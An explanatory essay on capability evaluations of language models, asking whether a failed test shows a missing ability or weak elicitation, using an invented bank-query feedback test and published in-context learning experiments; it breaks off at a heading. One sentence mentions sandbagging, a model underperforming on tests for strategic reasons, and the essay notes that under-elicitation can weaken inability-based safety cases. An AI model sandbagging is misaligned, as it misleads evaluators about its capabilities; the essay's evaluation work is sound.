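# Missing ability or failed elicitation: testing whether a language model can learn from feedback in its prompt

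## What capability evaluations measure and how models learn within a prompt

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, governments and outside testers run these evaluations on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually before release and often again afterwards. A model that passes a well-made test has the ability in question. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or may have it and fail for another reason.

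In an invented example, an evaluator tests whether a model can learn from feedback by having it sort bank customers' queries into categories such as "lost card" and "disputed charge". Each time the model picks the wrong category, the testing software writes "wrong" after the answer. With each new query, the model also receives all the earlier queries, its answers and the feedback. After two hundred queries, it still makes mistakes as often as it did at the start.

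Perhaps the model cannot learn from feedback of this kind. Or perhaps it can, and something in the test kept the ability from showing. The instructions might not have made clear what "wrong" referred to, for instance, or the model might have misreported its own record and treated a rejected answer as an accepted one. In that event the evaluator is looking at an elicitation failure: a test result below what the model could achieve, with the way of testing as the cause. (Linguists and psychologists draw a related line between competence and performance.)

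Decisions about the safety of powerful models also rest on inferring a missing ability from a failed test. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case based on inability. The developer chooses tasks that track the skills someone would need to cause severe harm, then measures how well the model does on them. Many of these tasks are stand-ins. For example, it would be unethical to test whether a model helps an amateur build a bioweapon, but a tester can check whether it passes a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Poor scores count as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and the developer can then argue that it needs no special safeguards. That argument fails if the model scored poorly because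 the tests didn't elicit an ability it has, even if the scores are accurate.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, takes the broader view that existing tests cannot yet establish that a model lacks a harmful capability. Learning from feedback makes this harder, since a model that is good at it can fail a task on the first attempt in an evaluation and later succeed with a user's coaching.

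Sandbagging, where a model performs below its abilities on a test for strategic reasons, is a different problem and needs different methods.

### The parts of a tested system

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use, so the bank model has the same weights at query two hundred as at query one.

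The prompt is the input from which the model produces its output. In a long exchange, it usually includes everything so far, including the model's own earlier answers. The context window is the limit on how much input the model can process at once. When the exchange exceeds that limit, the software running the model has to leave something out, often the oldest entries.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, and it often makes answers to complex tasks more accurate. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The program that keeps the bank record and adds "wrong" is a simple scaffold; a more elaborate one might let the model search its past errors or check a draft answer before submitting it. Fine-tuning is additional training, on a comparatively small set of data, that adapts a trained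 model to a task or makes it more useful in general. Unlike a chain of thought or a scaffold, it changes the model's weights.

### Three forms of in-context learning

In-context learning means improving at a task by using material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use the term very broadly in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They compare the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence so far with the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position. If the first has a lower expected loss (a measure of how bad its errors are), the history contains useful information, and training on sequences like that will produce some kind of in-context learning. On this view, a model learns in context when it follows an instruction, plays a role, uses an explanation or works out what a pronoun refers to.

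The bank record meets the condition because each "wrong" rules out one category for one query, and customers repeatedly ask similar things. But the condition concerns only the sequence and the best possible predictor, so a particular model may learn nothing from the record, even though it contains useful information.

Most research has studied learning from worked examples, where the prompt lists inputs with their correct outputs and ends on a new input. Lampinen and colleagues pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then end with "goodbye"; the model has to infer how the words in each pair are related and apply that relation to the new word. For the bank, somebody would first have to sort a batch of queries correctly and paste them into the prompt. Even a clear gain from such examples may not mean that the model learned something new from them. Lampinen and colleagues note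 that models sometimes perform accurately when the answers in the examples are random, which suggests that the examples only helped the model identify a task it had already learned in training.

Learning from rewards on its own answers requires more of a model, because no expert supplies the correct output and the model has to find it by trying. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts made of triplets: an input, the model's answer, and a reward for that answer. One of its tasks, Banking77, has bank customers' queries and 77 possible labels, which makes it close to the invented case. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), the reward is a number that follows each response, and the next prompt contains every earlier response with its number. Researchers disagree about how much the reward matters. Monea and colleagues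 saw almost no learning once they removed or inverted it, but *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that flipping or removing it barely changed the improvement.

The bank test belongs with these reward experiments, even though its feedback is a word. "Wrong" carries no more information than a score of zero, and Monea and colleagues also converted their numerical rewards into a statement of whether the answer was correct.

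Fuller verbal feedback tells the model something about what went wrong. The evaluator might write that the customer still has the card and is complaining about a payment. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of feedback in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, using a "teacher" model and a "student" model. The student attempts a problem. If an automatic check rejects the answer, the teacher comments on the error without giving away the solution, and the student tries again. The teacher has the reference solution or the results of hidden software tests. The researchers measured the share of problems solved within a given number of turns on four sets of hard problems, covering mathematics, visual puzzles, competitive programming and mixed reasoning.

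GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models all left many problems unsolved after several rounds of help. These scores date from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models. The gains that did occur are not explained by the teacher revealing solutions, since the researchers' checks flagged this in only 0.3% of cases on average. On the mathematics set, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy on the first attempt, but GPT-5 gained more from the teacher's comments, which shows that models with similar initial accuracy can differ in how well they use feedback.

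Klissarov and colleagues also found that training on such dialogues brought the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash almost level with the larger Pro on that mathematics set. Models without this training tended to repeat their first answers. A model of Flash's size can therefore be trained to respond better to feedback, but the improved score doesn't show whether the training added an ability or brought out one the model already had.

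In-context feedback is information in the prompt about how good the model's earlier attempts were. Rewards and comments both count, but worked examples do not, because they give correct answers without any assessment of those attempts.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or contradicts its prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both kinds. An open-source model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The literature calls such false claims about the world extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the word was in the question and has one D.

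Their explanation is largely statistical. A model can't infer facts that follow no pattern, and it has little evidence for one that appeared only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training does not remove the problem, because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that gives that answer when it is uncertain.

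However, missing knowledge does not explain every wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. Models often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In a companion set of 500 everyday choices, the tempting option broke a constraint stated or implied in the question. One question in the paper asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Across the 500 choices, error rates ranged from 3.6% for the Gemini model to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

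Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations so common in training data (short distances go with walking) that they outweigh what the prompt requires. Their evidence is behavioural, and they did not observe this happening inside the network. Still, the pattern of answers shows that a model can give a false answer while having the facts it needed for the true one.

In the bank test, a false statement about when the bank was founded would do no harm. But if the model states that its last answer was correct when the record marks it "wrong", the error could undermine all its later answers, because the model would be working from corrections it had misread. An evaluator who suspects that hallucination is the cause therefore needs to look mainly for claims that contradict the prompt.

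### Elicitation

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability it has, from wording the prompt to fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*:

- prompts that encourage the model to think strategically or break a task into parts
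- access to tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator or a program picks the best
- an agent scaffold that guides the model through rounds of decisions and revisions
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work or debate it.

According to AISI, research indicates that techniques like these can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. AISI does not name the research, but the source is very probably *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which gives the same figures.

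Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit for improvements on different tests. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and developers would need compute *C′* to train a model that reaches the same score without that technique. The ratio *C′/C* is the "compute-equivalent gain". For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

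Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, but no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, often could calculate only a lower bound, and say that they lack high confidence in any single estimate. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. Many current models write a chain of thought without being asked, so an evaluator should not expect the same gain from requesting one. The range is good evidence that the choice of technique can matter a great deal, but an evaluator can't reliably use it to estimate how much they have missed.

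"Elicitation" can also mean more than one thing. AISI describes experiments that "unlock or enhance" abilities. A clearer instruction may unlock a skill the model already had, while a calculator gives it the results of arithmetic that it may still be unable to do alone. Which of these an evaluator should count depends on the purpose of the test. Shah and colleagues are concerned with misuse, so they focus on the score a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, whether by fine-tuning, better prompts or more computation per answer. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise ties the resources for elicitation to those that the relevant threat actors have. But some further improvement is always possible, and Shah and colleagues treat how much effort is enough as an open question.

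Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, but more effort can also distort a result. An evaluator who keeps rewording the prompt until the score rises on the same two hundred bank queries may only have fitted the prompt to those queries. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of both errors. To avoid the second, it asks evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results from another. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine governments and the European Union.

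A score therefore describes a model together with the way it was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made far more difference than changing the model version. The evaluator at the bank has so far found only that one model, given one set of instructions and one-word corrections, did not improve over two hundred queries.

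## What a failed test does and does not show

"The model cannot learn from feedback" could mean several things, and the evaluator at the bank has to choose one before deciding whether the result supports it. The claim might cover only one-word corrections or every kind of feedback, and it might apply to the model alone or to the model with whatever memory and tools a scaffold could add. The evaluator should also specify what counts as learning, perhaps ten more correct answers in the last fifty queries than in the first fifty. The evaluator needs an argument for any claim broader than the result itself.

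Researchers have no agreed definition of a capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of a rigorous definition among the open problems. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes that a capability is a stable pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items. Under that definition, a single failed item is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, since the cause may be a random slip, ambiguous wording or a scoring program that parsed the answer incorrectly.

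With two hundred queries, random slips are an unlikely explanation for the bank result. The number of queries does much less to rule out the other two causes, because every query came with the same instructions and went through the same checking program. If that program accepts "lost card" but rejects "Lost card.", it will mark correct answers as wrong throughout the test.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

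To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the evaluator needs three premises:

1. The test calls on the ability. A model that could learn from feedback would normally improve on it.
2. Nothing else blocked success, such as an unclear instruction or a fault in the scoring.
3. The conditions were adequate: the model had enough feedback, enough room in its context window and enough computation.

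If all three premises are true, a model with the ability would have improved, so this model's failure to improve shows that it lacks the ability. But the score alone isn't enough to determine whether the premises are true.

Linguists and psychologists have dealt with this problem since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms so that they apply to a model without assuming that it knows things as people do. Performance is how closely behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and perform badly because of panic.

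Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models guard carefully against crediting a model with an ability when it passed the test by cheating, but tend to overlook the opposite mistake of concluding from a failed test that the ability is missing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this second mistake from child psychology. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Similarly, a model that has had only its initial training may be unable to answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

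### Three kinds of obstacle

Causes of failure that lie outside the tested ability are what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors. They describe three kinds in language models.

The most familiar reason a model fails a test of an ability it has is an auxiliary demand, which is something the test requires that is not part of the ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied an example from grammar. A tester can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from tracking grammar, so a model may fail the question and still be sensitive to the rule. The bank test also has auxiliary demands. For instance, the model has to write each category name exactly as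 the checking program expects.

A model may also lack the computation it needs during the test. Language models do a limited amount of calculation before each word they produce, and a chain of thought gives them more. One experimental model can repeat an internal calculation as many times as the tester allows without writing anything down. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and the same question, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more of them.

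The remaining kind is interference, where a network has a mechanism that solves the problem but another process disrupts it. The evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers found that one such network had formed a general method while it was still doing poorly on new sums. Answers memorised earlier in training were interfering with that method, and performance improved once further training had removed them.

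These networks did one simple task, so the finding doesn't show how often interference explains the failures of a large language model. Interference could explain the car-wash errors described earlier, in which a common association outweighed what the question required. It could also explain why a bank model keeps answering "lost card" whenever a query contains the word "card", regardless of what is in the record. But in both cases the evaluator sees only the answers and has to guess at the process that produced them.

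Auxiliary demands and interference make the second premise false, and a shortage of computation makes the third one false.

### When people get training and models do not

English verbs agree with their subjects even when other nouns come in between. In "The dogs that the girl beside the horses feeds are hungry", "are" agrees with "dogs" and "feeds" agrees with "girl". Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. Lampinen replied in 2023 that the people and the models had not taken the same test.

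The human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, as Millière and Rathkopf recount, while the models had been given the sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

A handful of sentences is very little to learn English agreement from, so the examples seem more likely to have shown the models what to do with grammar they had already learned than to have taught them new grammar. Either way, the original comparison could not show that models lack an ability that people have, because only the people had been prepared for the test.

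The evaluator at the bank can't simply copy Lampinen's remedy. If the prompt contains correctly sorted bank queries, a later improvement might come from those rather than from the feedback. An example from another subject would be safer. The prompt could show someone sorting groceries, being told "wrong" after one answer, and choosing differently the next time a similar item comes up. This would show the model what "wrong" means without revealing any of the bank's categories.

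### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

The other dispute is harder to settle. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) found that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of the analogy problems tested. In a typical letter problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver must say what "i j k l" becomes. Most people answer "i j k m".

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-3 had grasped the general idea of moving one letter along or was relying on an alphabet it had seen many times. They gave people and three OpenAI models the same kinds of problem with invented alphabets, in which either 2 to 20 letters had changed places or symbols replaced the letters. They reasoned that a solver with a robust grasp of the abstract rule should do about as well as with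 the normal alphabet. On the simplest problems people did, but the models' scores fell sharply. On more complex problems both groups did poorly even with the normal alphabet, so the contrast was weaker.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. They argued that solving such a problem requires counting to find the positions of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that language models counted badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t. In one example, the last letter of a string moves two places along the alphabet, and the solver must make the same change to "k w b f". GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions, described the rule in words, and gave the correct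 answer, "k w b t".

With code, GPT-4 got 70 of 120 problems right, a score statistically indistinguishable from that of the human participants. Without code, it did much worse than they did. GPT-4 does not seem to have relied on the code for the reasoning. Webb and colleagues say the model used code only to find positions. The code in the printed example also applies the shift, but the model had already worked out the rule itself by then. One group of failures also supports the counting explanation. On nine of ten problems of one type, the model did not use code to measure the gap between letters, assumed the gap was one when it was two, and got the answer wrong.

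However, the two versions of the test differed in more than GPT-4's ability to count. Without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, the model usually reasoned at length before answering, and the researchers ran the problem again whenever it declined to commit to an answer. They also changed the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the written reasoning, in which case the obstacle was partly too little computation. A version with written reasoning and no code would have helped to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the code.

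Lewis and Mitchell also have some evidence against the counting explanation. They asked the models which letter came just before or after a given one in each invented alphabet, and the models were generally right. This makes counting a less convincing explanation for failures on problems that need only a single step. It remains possible, since a model can find a neighboring letter when asked directly and still lose track in the middle of a longer problem.

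Most of these results are compatible if the claims are kept narrow. GPT-4 was much worse at these analogies when it had to answer immediately in an unfamiliar alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell set out to measure robustness under simple prompts, and did not try chain-of-thought prompts or models trained to reason. GPT-4 could solve such problems about as well as people when it had space to reason and a means of counting, so its earlier failures were poor evidence that it lacked the ability. These models are now several generations old, but whenever a newer model fails on an unfamiliar version of a task, there is still the question of whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to elicit it.

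### Whether any failure can be excused

A sceptic may object that this way of arguing can explain away any failure. There will always be something the evaluator did not control, so the failure could always be blamed on counting, the wording, the format of the answer or some other obstacle. No test could then show that an ability is missing.

The objection that some obstacle caused the failure needs to be tested, because it implies a prediction that could turn out to be false. The evaluator should write down in advance the suspected cause and what should happen once it is removed, then run a repair test, which means correcting only that cause and checking whether performance recovers. If performance stays flat, that explanation is ruled out. Someone can still propose another cause, but they must also make a new prediction. Each failed repair makes it more likely that the ability is missing,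 although no number of them makes it certain.

A good prediction also specifies where performance should *not* improve. Help with counting should raise scores on problems that require counting and leave other scores about the same. Lewis and Mitchell found another weakness that this help would probably not affect. They used puzzles in which a grid of digits follows a rule and one entry is missing. In the original puzzles, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. When they moved it, people did as well as before and the models did much worse. These puzzles have no unfamiliar alphabet, so anyone who attributes this failure to something other than missing ability needs to identify a different obstacle and test for it in a different experiment.

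The evaluator must also refuse any help that does the learning for the model. Suppose the evaluator in the bank example suspects that the model is failing because the record is long and untidy. Putting each query, answer and verdict in a table would still leave the model to work out what the verdicts imply. But if another system writes a summary saying that complaints about payments belong under "disputed charge", the model no longer has to work that out. One way to tell these kinds of help apart is to ask whether a model that could not learn from feedback at all would still benefit. Such a model would benefit from the summary, because it would only need to follow a written rule.

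Millière and Rathkopf think that looking inside the model is the most direct way to establish whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. This could settle cases that repair tests leave open, but it requires access to the weights. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this requirement has mostly confined such research to small models and narrow tasks. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a company's model has to change the test and see whether the answers change.

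### Success when the model tries

Philosophers also use the conditional analysis of ability to separate missing abilities from excusable failures. On this analysis, a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. A pianist asleep on a train is still able to play.

To apply this to a language model, the evaluator needs a definition of "trying" that doesn't depend on the model having intentions. Based on its answers alone, a model can be counted as trying to do a task if its answer changes when something relevant changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a model that is trying to add 23 + 34 will give a different answer if 23 is changed to 24, but the same answer if "+" is replaced with "plus". The model has the ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is trying.

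Suppose a hallucination leads the bank model to treat its rejected answer "lost card" as accepted and repeat it for a similar query. To find out whether the model was trying to learn from the feedback, the evaluator changes "wrong" to "right" in the record and runs the query again. If the answer stays the same, the model was not responding to the verdict and so was not trying to learn from it. Under the conditional analysis, this failure then does not count against the model's ability to learn from feedback.

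If a model gives the same answer whether the feedback is "wrong" or "right", it seems too generous to conclude that it wasn't trying. A model that can't learn from feedback would do the same, because responding to verdicts is a large part of that ability. With addition, trying and succeeding are easy to tell apart, because a model can respond to the numbers and still get the sum wrong. Here the test for trying is almost the same as the test for the ability, so it would excuse the models that the evaluator wants to identify.

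In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) examines why an objection associated with Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm is so powerful against conditional accounts of ability. A person with a severe phobia might succeed in picking up a spider if she tried, yet be unable to try, and most people would hesitate to say that she can pick it up. Similarly, a model that would learn well if it read its record accurately, but almost never reads it accurately, has the ability to learn from feedback only in a weak sense.

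Whether the hallucination counts as a failure depends on what the evaluator is testing. To test whether the model can draw the right lesson from feedback it has understood, the evaluator should try to remove the hallucination, because misreading the record gets in the way. But if the test is whether the model will improve when the bank leaves it alone with its own record, the hallucination is a failure, because reading the record correctly is part of that ability.

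### At best and reliably

Saying that a model "can" do a task also leaves unclear how often it succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a given task on one attempt. Success is effectively impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and reliable above the higher one. Between the two, the model can solve the task but does not do so reliably.

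Even the strongest current models sometimes fail very easy questions that they are able to answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's score when given several chances and its score when it had to be right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

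Some drop is bound to happen, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so their scores probably understate how reliable models are on simple questions in general. But the top five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their errors on this exam are much better evidence of inconsistency than of missing abilities.

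Which kind of claim matters depends on the decision. A bank choosing software needs a model that learns reliably. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill must also rule out occasional success, since an attacker can keep trying. The evaluator's two hundred queries are weak evidence for this stronger claim. They amount to only one attempt at learning, because each answer became part of the record for the next query. If the model would learn in one such run out of five, a single run had an 80% chance of showing no learning.

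## Building a test that can detect learning from feedback

The bank test could have missed real learning even with clear instructions and faultless scoring. The suggested requirement was ten more correct answers in the last fifty queries than in the first fifty. For a model that gets about 40% of its answers right, the difference between two blocks of fifty has a standard deviation of about five answers from chance alone. A model that had really improved by five answers in fifty would therefore meet the requirement only about one time in six.

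Two hundred queries may also be too few to learn from. If the test uses the 77 categories of Banking77 and the model starts out right 17% of the time, as one model did in Monea and colleagues' experiments, it will give only about 34 correct answers unless it improves. More than half of the categories would then have no confirmed example in the record.

### A baseline, a learning curve and a ceiling

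A better test first measures a baseline, the model's accuracy with no record in its prompt. Without it, the evaluator can't separate what the model learned from what it could already do. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which runs models through sequences of tasks, lists average gain separately from average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average score (0.196 and 0.189) but different average gains (0.241 and 0.189).

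Next, the evaluator sets aside a fixed group of test queries that never enter the record. At regular intervals, the software puts each test query after the current record and scores the answer without storing it. These scores, plotted in order, form a learning curve. The test queries stay the same, so the curve can't rise just because later queries happened to be easier. With 500 test queries, the chance variation in each score is about two percentage points, compared with about seven for a block of fifty.

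The curve should show the model's current answers, not its best answer so far. This matters when a model retries the same problem, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues, who plotted both. A model that learns nothing but has a 10% chance of success on every try has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries, so its best score will climb anyway.

The evaluator also needs to measure a ceiling, which is the model's accuracy when its prompt is filled with correct worked examples. If those examples raise accuracy from 17% to 85%, the model can learn the categories from its prompt, so a flat curve under feedback suggests a problem with learning from feedback in particular. If the examples barely help, a flat curve is little evidence about feedback, because the model couldn't learn the categories even when given the answers.

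### Three ways of keeping the record

Monea and colleagues built their experiments this way. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and added the small Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B for the hardest versions of the tasks. The models had to sort short texts into categories:

- Banking77: bank customers' queries, 77 categories
- CLINC150: requests of many kinds, 150 categories such as "calendar update"
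- NLU: things people say to a robot at home, 68 categories
- TREC: questions by broad type, 6 categories
- TREC-fine: the same questions by narrower type, 50 categories.

The models had no list of the categories. The software restricted the form of their answers, which should have kept minor misspellings from counting as errors. The models received praise for right answers and rejection for wrong ones, with instructions to use this feedback to improve. Each run lasted 10,000 queries, or 5,000 for the two TREC tasks, with a check on 500 held-out queries after every 500 steps. The invented bank test would have ended before the first check.

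Every run repeated the same steps. The software built a prompt from earlier attempts, added a new query, collected the model's answer, compared it with the correct category, and decided whether to store the attempt. The researchers compared three procedures, which differed in what they stored and what they put back in the prompt:

1. *Naive* stores every attempt with its verdict and puts all of them in the prompt. Once the context window is full, it drops the oldest.
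2. *Naive+* stores an attempt only if the answer was right, and puts all the stored attempts in the prompt. It also makes the model's output more random, so that the model tries more categories.
3. *Stochastic* also stores only right answers. For each new query it goes through the store and includes each attempt with a probability of 10%, so the model sees a different selection every time.

On Banking77, accuracy on the held-out queries changed as follows between the start and the end of a run:

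| Procedure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17.2% → 10.4% | 6.4% → 17.4% |
| Naive+ | 15.2% → 64.8% | 7.0% → 57.2% |
| Stochastic | 17.2% → 66.0% | 6.2% → 72.2% |
| Ceiling (correct worked examples) | 84.6% | 86.2% |

Naive did not produce reliable learning. Qwen improved on Banking77, but on three of the other four tasks it ended below its starting point. Naive+ and Stochastic raised accuracy on all five tasks with both models. Adding randomness to Naive did not make it work, so the extra randomness in Naive+ can't explain the gap between Naive and Naive+. Naive+ was less steady than Stochastic, with sudden dips in accuracy that often reversed soon afterwards, so a single score at the end of a run could have been misleading.

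The bank test is essentially the Naive procedure stopped after two hundred queries. The evaluator's model could produce the same flat result and still reach 60% or 70% if given a different record and more time.

### Changing only the feedback

A performance curve can rise for reasons other than feedback. A record of thousands of bank queries shows the model what customers ask and what the answers look like, which may help even if none of the answers is marked right or wrong. To measure that effect, the evaluator repeats the run without the feedback.

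As a harsher control, the evaluator can invert the feedback, swapping "right" and "wrong". A model that relies on the feedback should do worse when it is false than when it is true. Real users make mistakes, so the evaluator can also flip a small share of the feedback to test whether the model can still learn from it.

Monea and colleagues ran all these controls with Llama on two of the tasks. The final accuracies were:

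| What the record contained | Naive, Banking77 | Stochastic, Banking77 | Stochastic, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 64.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All attempts, true feedback | 18.4% | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All attempts, a tenth of the feedback flipped | 17.4% | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All attempts, inverted feedback | 9.8% | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| All attempts, no feedback | 3.4% | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Failures only | 6.0% | 21.4% | 20.8% |
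| *Accuracy at the start* | *about 15%* | *17.2%* | *24.6%* |

The researchers report almost no learning when feedback is missing or inverted. That matches the results for Naive, which lost accuracy in both conditions, but not for Stochastic, whose accuracy rose by about 14 points on each task with no feedback and by 20 points on CLINC150 with inverted feedback.

Using the whole record, Stochastic still scored 15 points higher with true feedback than without feedback on Banking77, and 19 points higher on CLINC150. But an evaluator who skipped the run without feedback would have credited feedback with the whole rise from 17.2% to 45.8% on Banking77, nearly twice the gain the comparison supports.

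A weakness of these controls is that each run builds its own record. If a model does badly early on, it collects fewer right answers to learn from, so a small initial difference can grow. Kwon and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by fixing the record. They collected five attempts at each programming problem, put the same five in every prompt, and changed only the rewards. Across 360 problem-model pairs, the true rewards beat both flipped and random ones in only 14. In 133, the record helped but the true rewards didn't beat both alternatives, and in the other 213 the record didn't help.

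This is weaker evidence against learning from rewards than it first seems. Where the record gave no benefit, there was no improvement for the rewards to explain. In the remaining 147 pairings, Kwon and colleagues counted a tie as no effect. If the rewards were useless and there were no ties, the true rewards would still have come out best of three in about a third of these pairings by chance. They did so in fewer than a tenth, so ties were probably common, perhaps because the problems were too easy or too hard for any reward to matter.

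The tasks differ too. A model that retries a programming problem can inspect its old code and find the bug without knowing the score. A bank model gets much less information from its old answer, which is just a category name. Both results can therefore be correct for their own tasks, and an evaluator can't assume that a result about feedback on programs will hold for feedback on categories.

### Labels without meaning

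A model can also get help from the category names. It can file "I can't find my card" under "lost card" without having learned anything from the record, because the name describes the query. Meaningful names can also hinder learning. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), models chose repeatedly among three options with different rewards. Qwen3-32B lost far more reward when the worst option was named "Highest" than when the options were named with random strings.

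To remove both effects, the evaluator can replace each name with an arbitrary one, such as "label_1042", and keep the same replacement throughout the run. The model's accuracy then starts close to zero and can improve only if the model works out from its prompt which queries belong with which label.

Monea and colleagues did this for all five tasks. With Naive+ and no worked examples, Llama rose from 2.0% to 45.4% on Banking77, and Qwen2.5 7B from 1.4% to 44.2%. They saw no improvement over the baseline when they removed the rewards, though they did not plot those runs. This is their best evidence that the learning comes from feedback, because seeing queries and answers without rewards no longer helps once the labels are meaningless.

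Arbitrary labels can also make a test too hard. A model that knows nothing about 77 labels has to guess until it is right, and only then does it have a correct example to learn from. Gemini reached 21.4% on this version of Banking77 with Stochastic. With one correct example for each label at the start of the prompt, it began at 44.0% and reached 79.2%. Its low score in the first condition came largely from trouble finding the right answers, and an evaluator who ran only that condition might have concluded that Gemini could not use right answers once it had them.

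### Learning from successes

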